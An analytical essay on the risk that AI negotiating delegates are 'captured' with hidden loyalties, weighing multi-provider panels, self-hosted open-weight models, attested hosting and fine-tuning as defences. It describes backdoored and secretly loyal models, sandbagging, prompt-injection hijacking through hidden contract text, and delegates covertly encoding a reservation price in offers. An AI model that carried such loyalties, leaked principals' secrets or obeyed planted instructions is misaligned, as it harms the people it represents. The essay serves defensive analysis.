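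A panel can also be unsafe when the average correlation between its members is low. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of models, the average correlation across the panel can fall while its majority decisions get worse. Two captured members in a panel of ten might have this effect, because they would agree with each other but differ from the rest, making the panel look more diverse.

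r itself can be high only if something affects several providers at once, such as the poisoned training data mentioned earlier. An attacker who planted documents on the web could reach several models without entering any company's offices. However, companies filter and combine data differently, so the same documents might create a loyalty in one model and have no effect on another.

Training one model on another's outputs could also spread a loyalty. Tieman and Markou suspect that this practice, called distillation, helps make models similar, but they offer this only as an intuition. Suppose a company trains its delegate on thousands of negotiations that a captured delegate conducted. If one insurer always got slightly better terms in those examples, the new delegate might learn to give them too, even if everyone who trained it was honest. A loyalty that depends on a rare signal would probably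 be harder to pass on this way, because few of the examples would contain the signal.

Providers whose models have nothing else in common can still share hosting. Manrique and colleagues reached all 15 of their models through one service, OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies. This was sensible for an experiment, but a panel built the same way would have a single point of failure, because anyone who controlled the service could read every member's instructions or alter all their answers.

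The Autorité de la concurrence wants regulators to pay close attention to cloud companies' model marketplaces, such as Amazon's Bedrock, and to large technology companies' investments in rival AI firms. Its concern is competition, but the same connections matter for capture. A minority investor could influence managers at two companies that principals believe to be independent, even if it cannot change how a model is trained.

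A principal choosing a panel should therefore ask different questions from a researcher measuring errors. The most important are who trained each model and on whose outputs, whose machines run it, and who could give orders to its managers. Companies do not always publish the answers, especially about training data. If all the panel's messages pass through one piece of software, whoever controls that software could change the result without capturing any of the models.

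### The arithmetic of a three-member panel

Suppose a principal uses delegates from three providers, each with a 5% chance of capture. If the captures are independent, the chance that an attacker controls at least two is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

For decisions by majority vote, the panel is therefore about seven times as safe as a single delegate. But the chance that at least one member is captured is

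1 − (1 − p)³ = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If all three panel members know the reservation price, one captured member is enough to leak it. A leak is therefore almost three times as likely as with a single delegate.

Now suppose that 2 percentage points of each provider's 5% risk come from a common cause that would capture all three providers at once. Each provider's separate risk is then about 3%. The chance of a captured majority rises to 2.3%, nearly all from the common cause. In the variance formula, this corresponds to an r of about 0.39.

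| Event | Independent captures | 2 of the 5 points from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| A single delegate is captured | 5% | 5% |
| At least one of three is captured | 14% | 11% |
| At least two of three are captured | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| All three are captured | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The risk of a leak falls slightly in the last column because the captures are more likely to happen together. Requiring all three members to approve a deal would protect very well against a tilt if captures were independent, but it would do little against the common cause.

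Adding members does not solve this problem. Going from three providers to five with the same common cause would lower the chance of a captured majority only from 2.3% to 2.0%, and would raise the chance that at least one member could leak from 11% to 16%. A principal would gain more from finding three providers with separate hosting and training data than from adding two that share them.

In the bicycle example, a leak to the seller could cost the buyer almost all of the $50 gain. With one delegate, the expected loss from leaks is up to 5% of $50, or $2.50. With three delegates that are all given the buyer's limit, it is up to $7.13. The panel's majority vote reduces the expected loss from a $3 tilt by only 13 cents, so sharing the limit with the whole panel could leave the buyer worse off than using one delegate.

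### Keeping the reservation price secret

A better design gives the reservation price only to the delegate that negotiates. A checker from another provider sees only the final terms and public information, such as the prices of similar bicycles. The chance of a leak then returns to 5%. A captured checker could not tell the seller anything new about the terms, because the seller already knows them. The checker doesn't need to know the limit, because simple software under the principal's control can confirm that the price is below $500.

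This design is weak because a price of $453 looks normal. If an honest checker catches half of all tilts, a tilt succeeds with a probability of 5% × (5% + 95% × 50%), or about 2.6%. If the checker catches only one tilt in ten, the probability is 4.5%, hardly better than with no checker. Such a check is probably more useful for contracts, where a strange exception or fee may stand out, than for small price differences.

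The principal can make small tilts easier to see by asking for estimates before the bargaining starts. Three delegates could separately estimate a fair price from public information, without learning the reservation price. If the two honest delegates suggest $449 and $451, a captured third delegate cannot push the median above $451, even by suggesting $480, which would raise the average to $460. The principal can then compare the final price with the median. This works only if the honest estimates are close together, and it would not correct a mistake that all three shared.

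The negotiating delegate may not need the full reservation price at first. A buyer willing to pay $500 could set a limit of $460 and require the delegate to ask before going higher. If the delegate leaked that limit, the seller could hold out for $460 but would not know about the other $40. But a seller with a real minimum of $470 might leave before the buyer raised the limit. In a complicated contract, the delegate might also miss a useful exchange, such as paying more for faster delivery.

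The checker should form its own view before seeing the negotiator's explanation. Pavlíček and colleagues used this principle in a fact-checking procedure they call a Tribunal. Two models select quotations for and against a claim, and software confirms that the quotations are genuine. An auditor reads them without being told which model chose them or what they were supposed to prove. The software then derives a verdict from the auditor's findings. A contract checker could likewise read the clauses without the negotiator's reasons for accepting them.

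In the experiment, the auditor had the most influence on the outcome. Changing the size of the model that selected quotations switched 8% to 10% of the results between right and wrong, compared with 19% to 20% for the auditor's model. Attackers would therefore have good reason to capture the auditor in a similar panel. A captured auditor could not propose a bad deal, but it could keep rejecting offers from the beneficiary's competitors.

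### Money, delay and deadlock

Panels need more computation and time than a single model. In the fact-checking experiment, a single small Qwen model used about 3,750 tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and took 46 seconds per claim. The Tribunal needed about 17,200 tokens and 111 seconds, even with the same small model in every role. With the larger Qwen model, it took almost five minutes. Such delays would be acceptable for an annual supply contract but awkward in a market where offers expire in a minute.

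If the consultancy estimate of $1.20 for a complex agent task is roughly right, two extra delegates would cost about $2.40. If a captured delegate gives away 3% of the surplus, reducing the risk from 5% to 0.7% saves about 0.13% of the surplus on average. The panel would then pay for itself only in negotiations with a surplus above roughly $1,900, ignoring leaks and delay. With the common cause included, the threshold would be about $3,000.

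Asking the same model several times is simpler than mixing providers, and it can cancel out some random errors. Pavlíček and colleagues found that a vote among five answers from the small Qwen model was right on 196 of 300 claims, compared with 186 for a single answer. But repetition doesn't protect against capture, because a captured model could favour the same beneficiary every time.

Stricter voting rules also lead to more deadlocks. All nine models in Kohli's panel agreed on only 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on about 9% of those. When Tieman and Markou required four of five models to agree, the more diverse panels answered fewer questions and were no more accurate when they did answer. A panel chosen for its variety may need the principal's help more often, which makes delegating less convenient.

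The principal has to decide in advance what happens when the panel disagrees. If disagreement means no deal, any captured member can block any deal. With three independent providers, there would be a 14% chance that someone could use one of them to block agreements with a competitor. If the negotiator's deal stands unless the checker raises a specific objection, deadlocks are less common, but a captured negotiator benefits whenever the checker is unsure.

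The fact-checking study tested a rule of this second kind. On its own, the Tribunal with the small model reached no verdict on 132 of the 300 claims and was right on 164, fewer than the single model. Using the single model's answer wherever the Tribunal reached no verdict raised the number of correct answers to 195. But the Tribunal also replaced seven correct answers with wrong ones. In a negotiation, the principal could reduce that risk by pausing to review the disputed term when the checker objects, rather than letting the checker rewrite the deal.

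## Does running an open-weight delegate on one's own machines remove the risk?

Every member of a panel still runs on machines that some provider controls. A principal can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machines. Self-hosting rules out several forms of capture, but any loyalty trained into the model remains in the downloaded weights.

### What changes when the provider is gone

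A provider that runs a delegate can replace the model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. A downloaded model stays the same until the principal changes it, so the principal can test it for a month and know that the same model will do the bargaining. They can confirm this by comparing checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the file.

The provider also no longer sees the reservation price or the delegate's notes and drafts, which all stay on the principal's machine. Lawfare quotes a company that used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by an attacker. Because the company hosted an open-weight model itself, it could guarantee that no sensitive data had to go elsewhere.

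Running the model locally also prevents anyone at the provider from steering a particular bargain. With a hosted delegate, an employee could add a hidden instruction when a favoured insurer appeared and delete it afterwards. The provider could also treat clients differently, as Crypto AG did. A developer that publishes one file gives everyone the same model, so any hidden loyalty must also be in the copies researchers examine, and they may find it even years later.

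Self-hosting also protects against losing access. The US government could restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 because customers reached them through Anthropic, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running.

A loyalty trained into the model's parameters, or weights, can still work without any contact with the developer. The delegate has to read the counterparty's messages, which may contain the beneficiary's name or a phrase that activates the loyalty. It also has to send offers, which could carry a code. If a captured delegate opened at $410.50, a seller who knew the code might take the 50 cents to mean that the buyer will pay up to $500. The principal could round every offer to whole dollars, but the delegate could hide the same information in its choice of words.

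The software around the model also remains a risk. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* lists the parts of an AI supply chain as training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Self-hosting gives the principal control of the infrastructure, but other companies usually still supply most of the rest. A principal who runs a fixed model inside an agent program that updates itself every week is still exposed to silent updates.

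### Separate machines, shared weights

Suppose that half the clients of the largest provider in the illustrative market, 300 of the 1,000 principals, start hosting their own delegates. The companies that run delegates then have market shares of 30%, 25% and 15%, and each self-hoster has 0.1%. Measured by operator, H falls from 0.445 to about 0.175. But if all 300 download the same model, its developer supplies the weights for 30% of the market, and H measured by developer is 0.265. If they divide evenly among three developers, it is 0.205.

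Self-hosting therefore reduces concentration in each of these cases, but a loyalty in one popular open-weight model could affect as many principals as the largest provider still serves.

Most of the leading open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, including Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. About 70% of newly fine-tuned models started from a Chinese one. American alternatives exist, such as Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, but the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concludes that none can compete at the price and performance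 customers want.

The committees warn that companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and put it in other products without disclosing where it came from. Luria says, for example, that Cursor's coding model and a new legal model from Harvey both derive from Kimi, and that Thomson Reuters developed its in-house model from Qwen.

The committees also say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models and copy their abilities. If so, a principal who left a captured American provider might download a model that was trained on that provider's outputs. The report makes a political case against dependence on China, but its points about renaming and copying would apply to models from any country.

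The best evidence that open-weight models can treat clients unequally comes from programming. The American defence contractor Booz Allen (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials with four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, varying whom the user appeared to work for. According to Simis' *What's in America's Code?* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government. Qwen3-Coder's code was about 130% more vulnerable.

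Luria's company, Hirundo, found a smaller difference with another measure. Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app when the client was an American defence contractor instead of a Chinese one. Hirundo traced the difference to the weights, so it would persist on a customer's own machine.

Hirundo has an interest in the result because it publishes a modified version of the model. The anoni.net community reported in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) that it had found no independent replication by 1 November. Neither test shows that anyone intended the difference, which might come from associations in the training data. But a delegate with similar associations could bargain worse for some clients than for others, even if they ran it on their own machines.

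### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, compares models on an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own overall measure in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

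Other estimates cover narrower skills. Two measure hacking ability: the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also includes a test of reasoning about photographs of partly built furniture.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
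|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, tested April 2026, reported by Digital Watch | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

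Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones on unfamiliar tasks. An analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open-weight models were 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Questions from a public test may appear in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, which can prepare the model for that test.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On a public set of difficult science questions, the model scored 91.4%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9%. On an unpublished test of translating programs from one programming language to another, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5.

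Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, also finds open-weight models less robust in use, for example with very long texts. That could matter in a negotiation that lasts weeks and involves hundreds of pages.

None of these tests measures bargaining. The results on private tests are probably the better guide, since no delegate can have seen a counterparty's offers in advance. A six-month gap would be a greater disadvantage when closed models are improving quickly than when they are hardly changing.

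### What a weaker delegate loses

The most realistic evidence on how much users lose with a weaker delegate comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, let delegates trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The delegates then advertised and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. They agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

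All the delegates in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. Anthropic also ran three simulated markets with the same people and goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

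Participants rated the fairness of the deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. People who don't notice a difference of more than a tenth of the price would be even less likely to notice a small tilt.

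Telling a delegate to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on their prices once Anthropic adjusted for higher asking prices. Better instructions may therefore not make up for a weaker model, although they did matter in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition. The price differences may partly reflect Opus being better at finding good trades. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, who may have been less ruthless than strangers.

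In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property between nine models. The seller's delegate knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's had a budget, and they could bargain for up to 30 rounds. To estimate the cost of using a weaker delegate, the researchers compared results on 39 sales that every pairing had completed, with bargains between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline.

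Replacing the buyer's delegate with a weaker model raised the average price by 1% to 2%. Replacing the seller's delegate lowered the average price by about 7% when the replacement was either of two small Qwen models, and by 14% when it was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Expensive items probably dominate these results, because the average payment in the baseline was over $1.4 million.

The paper describes the seller's loss as lost profit, but its percentages are reductions in the price received. The percentage loss of profit would be larger because the seller's costs do not fall. If a dealer who bought a car for $8,000 sold it for $9,300 instead of $10,000, the price would be 7% lower and the profit 35% lower.

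Neither study measures the loss from choosing an open-weight delegate over a closed one. Both Claude models in Project Deal are closed. In the other study, the strong model, DeepSeek-R1, is open-weight, while the 14% loss came from GPT-3.5, an old closed model. In the comparison of all nine models, R1's total profit as a seller was 12 times that of GPT-3.5, close to the 13.3 times earned by GPT-4.1, the most profitable closed model. These results suggest that a delegate's ability matters more than whether its weights are public. Someone who self-hosts one of the largest open-weight models might therefore lose less than the two studies' figures suggest.

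Someone who runs a small model on a laptop might get worse deals, because bargaining results improved with size among six Qwen models. Small models can also break the principal's instructions. The smaller of the two Qwen models in the main experiment exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for R1. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a delegate that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer's limit was $500. Simple software could block such a purchase by checking the final price.

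A budget leak is harder to prevent. Some delegates revealed the buyer's budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to keep it secret unless necessary. Some sellers then based their offers on that figure, and buyers accepted prices above the ordinary retail price. A principal who self-hosts to keep the reservation price from the provider might still have a weak delegate that reveals it to the counterparty.

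### Hijacking and maintenance

A counterparty may also be able to take control of a delegate during the negotiation by hiding instructions in emails, websites or other material that the delegate reads. CAISI calls this "agent hijacking". In a negotiation, the counterparty writes much of this material. A seller could, for example, add white text to a white contract page, instructing the buyer's delegate to reveal its limit.

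CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models found them more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American models. GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026, when CAISI tested it on simulated office work with emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tried the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each task, and none succeeded. It then searched automatically for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones, though this second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

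Some of the remaining difference may come from protections outside the model. CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards their developers provide to the public, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A self-hoster would similarly have to add any filters. CAISI warns that results could differ on Z.ai's own service, so its findings may be more relevant to self-hosters than to Z.ai's customers.

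A commercial test gave a less favourable result. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 46.58 on a security index from F5, which sells security products, while a large Qwen model scored 81.13 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08. The index also covers jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its developer's rules, and this may explain part of the disagreement with CAISI. Because the two results for GLM-5.2 conflict, a principal should test the exact model and software they plan to use.

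Open weights make it easier for attackers to test their messages. An attacker who wants to hijack delegates that run on GLM-5.2 can download the model, try thousands of messages in private, and then send the most effective one to every delegate that uses the model. If the model were closed, its provider might notice the failed attempts and block the account.

The principal also has to maintain the machine. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, organisations that run the model themselves must manage access controls, logs, monitoring, security testing and policy enforcement. If they neglect this work, an intruder could read the reservation prices directly.

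Installing security updates quickly is becoming more important. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could do the same with the open-source programs that run AI models, because the developers of those programs also publish their fixes. A small firm that updates its delegate's software twice a year would be an easy target.

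Suppose 3 of a provider's 5 percentage points of capture risk come from updates, live steering and leaks, and the other 2 from training. If an open-weight developer has the same training risk, self-hosting reduces the principal's risk to 2%, as long as nobody breaks into the machine. If the chance of a break-in is more than about 3%, the principal would be safer with the provider. The losses would still be less correlated with self-hosting, because an attacker would usually have to break into 300 machines separately. Breaking into many of them would be much easier if they shared a flaw that their owners had not fixed.

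### What it takes to run one

The largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would occupy 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, the precision at which CAISI ran GLM-5.2. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would require 20 of them. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, 20 would cost $1,440 a day.

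A large company could spread this cost over thousands of negotiations, but it would make no sense for someone buying a bicycle. Smaller models are much cheaper. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before. A household could run a private delegate on its own computer, but that delegate might trail the leading models by closer to a year than six months. The household might also face a merchant that could afford the largest models, the imbalance that Zhu, Sun and colleagues expect to cost consumers most over many purchases.

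Future versions may also become harder to get. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A principal could keep using a version it had already downloaded under the existing terms, but its delegate would fall further behind its counterparties' delegates.

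### Renting a machine that proves what it runs

A principal who cannot afford suitable hardware can run an open-weight model on a cloud company's machines. With ordinary hosting, someone at the company might be able to read the delegate's memory or replace its model. Attested hosting makes both much harder. It uses a processor that can keep its work secret from the machine's owner and issue a signed report of the software it has loaded.

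The chip's manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key. When the delegate starts, the processor encrypts its memory and computes a fingerprint of the software, like the checksum of a downloaded file. The principal's computer sends a random number, and the processor signs a report containing that number and the fingerprint, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The principal's computer checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If both are correct, it sends the reservation price through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory. Otherwise, it doesn't send the price.

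A valid report is strong evidence that a particular program is running on a genuine processor with its protections switched on. The fingerprint must cover the weights as well as the program, or the cloud company could load a different model without changing the report. The principal also needs to learn which fingerprint to expect, either by building the software from its public code or by trusting someone who has.

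Attestation can confirm which model is running, but not that the model is loyal. If someone has trained a secret loyalty into the weights, the attestation report will correctly confirm that the disloyal model is running. Attestation also cannot prevent the delegate from leaking the reservation price by hiding it in an offer, or from obeying a malicious instruction in a contract.

A provider of closed models could use the same method by publishing a fingerprint of each version without releasing the weights. Each client's computer could refuse to connect if the fingerprint changed without notice. Clients could then use a leading model without exposing their reservation prices to the provider's staff or worrying about silent updates. They would also know they were getting a model that auditors had tested if the fingerprints matched. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles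 AI requests from Apple devices in a similar way. The devices refuse to send data to a server unless its software appears in a public log.

The principal still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make most of the processors that offer this protection for AI, so a stolen signing key or a flaw in a common design could affect many apparently independent hosts. Physical access is another weakness. In 2025, TEE.fail showed that cheap equipment attached to a server's memory could extract secret keys, which could then be used to forge attestation reports. A cloud company's staff have this kind of access, so attested hosting protects better against a curious employee or a remote intruder than against a company determined to spy on its customers.

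## Can a principal fine-tune disloyalty out of a delegate?

Self-hosting and attestation leave any loyalty in a model's weights intact. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples the principal chooses. It can make a delegate represent its principal better. It might also make delegates differ enough to disrupt a hidden tilt, or even erase a hidden loyalty, but the evidence for these two effects is much weaker.

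### What fine-tuning changes

Suppose a company has records of 2,000 negotiations with packaging suppliers. It turns each record into a training example that pairs the situation the delegate faced with the reply the company would have wanted. In one example, a supplier offers boxes for $10,400 with delivery in six weeks. The company cares more about speed than price, so the reply accepts the price but asks for delivery in four weeks.

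During training, the model is given the situation in each example and predicts the reply. A program then adjusts the weights slightly to bring the prediction closer to the example's reply, which is how Google Cloud describes supervised fine-tuning. The program does this for every example, often several times. Because the same weights handle many situations, the delegate's behaviour also changes in similar cases. After training on hundreds of examples that trade price for speed, it will probably propose such a trade to a new supplier.

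For reinforcement learning, the company needs a good scoring rule instead of good example replies. The delegate tries several replies to the same situation, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the rule rewards only low prices, the delegate may learn to neglect delivery.

The effect of fine-tuning is harder to predict in cases unlike the training data. If the model has a hidden bias towards a particular insurer, fine-tuning it on 2,000 packaging deals does not directly train against that bias.

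### Who holds the weights?

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes fine-tuning that Google offers as a service. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced a similar service, in which Amazon trains a private copy of the model for each customer. Other customers cannot use that copy, but the company that runs the service still holds the weights. The principal cannot examine the starting model or confirm what the training did to it. The principal also has to upload past bargains, which could show someone at a captured provider what terms the principal usually accepts.

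This kind of service may also disappear. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training from 6 January 2027.

A principal who downloads an open-weight model can choose every training example and keep an untouched copy for comparison. They can rent machines just for the training. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes such a service, with more than 30 open-weight models. The customer's code supplies the examples and rewards, while the company manages the chips and stores the resulting versions of the model. Thinking Machines promises not to train on customers' data, but the principal still has to trust it with the data and the weights.

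### A better representative

The best evidence that fine-tuning can improve a delegate comes from *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 10,298 cases in which an agent acts for someone in areas such as bargaining, complaints and financial advice. Many include private facts, such as a tenant's budget, that the agent may use but should not reveal.

The researchers trained three small open-weight models by reinforcement learning. After each reply, another model played the counterparty and tried to work out the private facts from the conversation. The agent earned points for advancing its principal's goal and lost points for facts the counterparty could reconstruct. The table shows how much private information leaked, weighted by how damaging each fact was.

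| Model | Original | With instructions about loyalty | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 54% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 19% | 6% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 57% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 16% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 12% | Not tested |

The fine-tuned models also made more progress on their tasks, so they had not just learned to say nothing. When two of them faced a new opponent, Claude Haiku 4.5, they kept more than four-fifths of their improvement. A self-hoster could therefore overcome one weakness of small delegates, their tendency to reveal the budget when a seller asks.

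The training has to address the right skill. Training Qwen3-4B only on school maths problems made it better at maths but worse at protecting its principal. Instructions can work better than training. When the counterparty supplied misleading evidence, Qwen3-4B made the right decision 73% of the time with instructions about loyalty and 66% after fine-tuning.

All the cases were artificial, and the researchers had not given any of the models a secret loyalty. Better bargaining could even make a tilt toward the beneficiary easier to overlook. Suppose a captured delegate secures 50 units from ordinary counterparties and 47 from the beneficiary. If fine-tuning raises these figures to 52 and 49, the principal sees better results with both, but the beneficiary still keeps 3 units more than an ordinary counterparty would.

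### Would a hidden tilt become less reliable?

If 600 principals fine-tune the same captured model on their own examples, they will have 600 different delegates. A signal from the beneficiary might then work on only some of them. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

The nearest evidence comes from Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They took versions of Qwen3-8B that performed a harmful action, such as transferring money, when a particular signal appeared, and fine-tuned them further, as a defender who didn't know the signal might. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the hidden behaviours. Roughly one in seven survived intact, and the others weakened or changed. The experiments varied both the hidden behaviour and the further training, so they cannot show how much 600 copies of one captured model would differ after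 fine-tuning.

Suppose each principal's fine-tuning has a 56% chance of erasing the tilt, independently of the others. About 264 of the 600 delegates would remain captured, and the beneficiary would collect 792 units instead of 1,800. That is less than the 1,000 units that capture cost in the earlier example, so an attacker who expected this might not attempt it.

Capture would still be correlated. If someone captured the provider, the number of disloyal delegates would nearly always be between 240 and 290, and otherwise it would be zero. In the housing association's vote, 264 such delegates would raise support for the builder's contract from 40% to 56%. The principals' results would also be more alike if many of them used the same training company or shared examples, since either could become a new common cause.

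More varied delegates would also be harder to compare. If one pays $453 for a bicycle when others pay $450, its owner could not easily tell whether a tilt or their own training examples caused the difference.

### Does further training erase a hidden loyalty?

Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) takes this as evidence that such training cannot dependably remove hidden behaviour from a model. More recent studies have found that further training sometimes works well, depending on how closely it matches the hidden behaviour.

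Ordinary training on clean examples has had mixed results in removing hidden behaviours. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), a short run left them intact. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that longer clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of a hidden behaviour from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that most of what remained survived later reinforcement learning.

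A short fine-tuning run can still use a lot of text. Bouger and colleagues used about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text, probably far more than most principals could collect from their own negotiations. The amount of training may therefore matter less than whether the examples cover the situation in which the model misbehaves.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) give the clearest support for this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They studied models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests. Training on a single correct answer from the same test restored every such model's full performance, while training on other tasks did not.

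A principal would find this hard to copy. The training would have to include good bargains with the beneficiary, whose identity the principal doesn't know. Test questions also have correct answers, but a record of a bicycle sale at $453 doesn't show that the seller would have taken $450. Training on records of a captured delegate's deals could pass on its tilt, as with distillation.

Taylor and colleagues also found that the training sometimes improved honest models, so an improvement doesn't prove that the original model was hiding its abilities. They warn that their models, which were trained to hide their abilities, may be easier to fix than models that do so without such training.

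Another approach is to train away a known behaviour and hope that unknown ones disappear with it. Bouger and colleagues tested this on six models with up to eight hidden behaviours, each set off by its own phrase. Training a Llama model to ignore the phrase that made it switch to German also stopped it from switching to French. But behaviours in which it wrote a fixed sentence remained almost fully active unless the researchers targeted them. Removing one behaviour seemed to remove another when both removals required similar changes inside the model.

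Huang, Puri and colleagues had more success. They first fine-tuned the model to respond to a signal chosen by the defender, then trained it to behave normally when that signal appeared. The original hidden behaviour then occurred less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. In models with several hidden behaviours, training away one that the defender knew about also removed 52 of 60 others. However, one cleaned model still contained traces of the original signal even though it behaved normally, and the researchers did not establish whether later training could revive the hidden behaviour.

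All this evidence comes from models that misbehave in fixed ways under particular conditions. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a broad loyalty is a different problem because it has no fixed trigger. A delegate that favours an insurer might recognise the company by its name, its subsidiaries or the wording of its contracts. If the delegate were trained to ignore only the name, it could still favour the insurer when it recognised the other signs.

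A broad loyalty could also be easier to weaken. If it affects many kinds of negotiation, the principal's ordinary examples are more likely to contradict it than they would a loyalty triggered by one rare phrase. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists removing a loyalty without knowing its trigger as an open question.

In the earlier self-hosting example, 2 percentage points of the capture risk came from loyalties introduced in the developer's training. If fine-tuning removed half of them, the principal would still face a risk of 1 percentage point, plus any risk added by the fine-tuning itself.

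### What the extra training costs

The computing needed to fine-tune a model can be cheap. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), reports that Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model by itself for $426. In 4 hours and 17 minutes, it wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own mistakes. The Qwen model's prediction error fell by about 15%. A small firm could afford this, but it would be trusting another company's model to train its delegate.

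Good training examples may be harder to get than computing power. *Loyal Agents* used 8,161 training cases, far more than a household would negotiate in a lifetime. The cases were synthetic, a Qwen model played the counterparty, and a DeepSeek model judged much of the result. A principal who did the same would also depend on the companies behind those models. A captured judge could reward the delegate for conceding to the party the capture was meant to benefit.

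Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the training examples don't cover. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters first tried simple fine-tuning, which made its models better at the targeted tasks but worse at others. The company then moved to longer, multi-stage training of an open-weight model, a process few small firms could manage.

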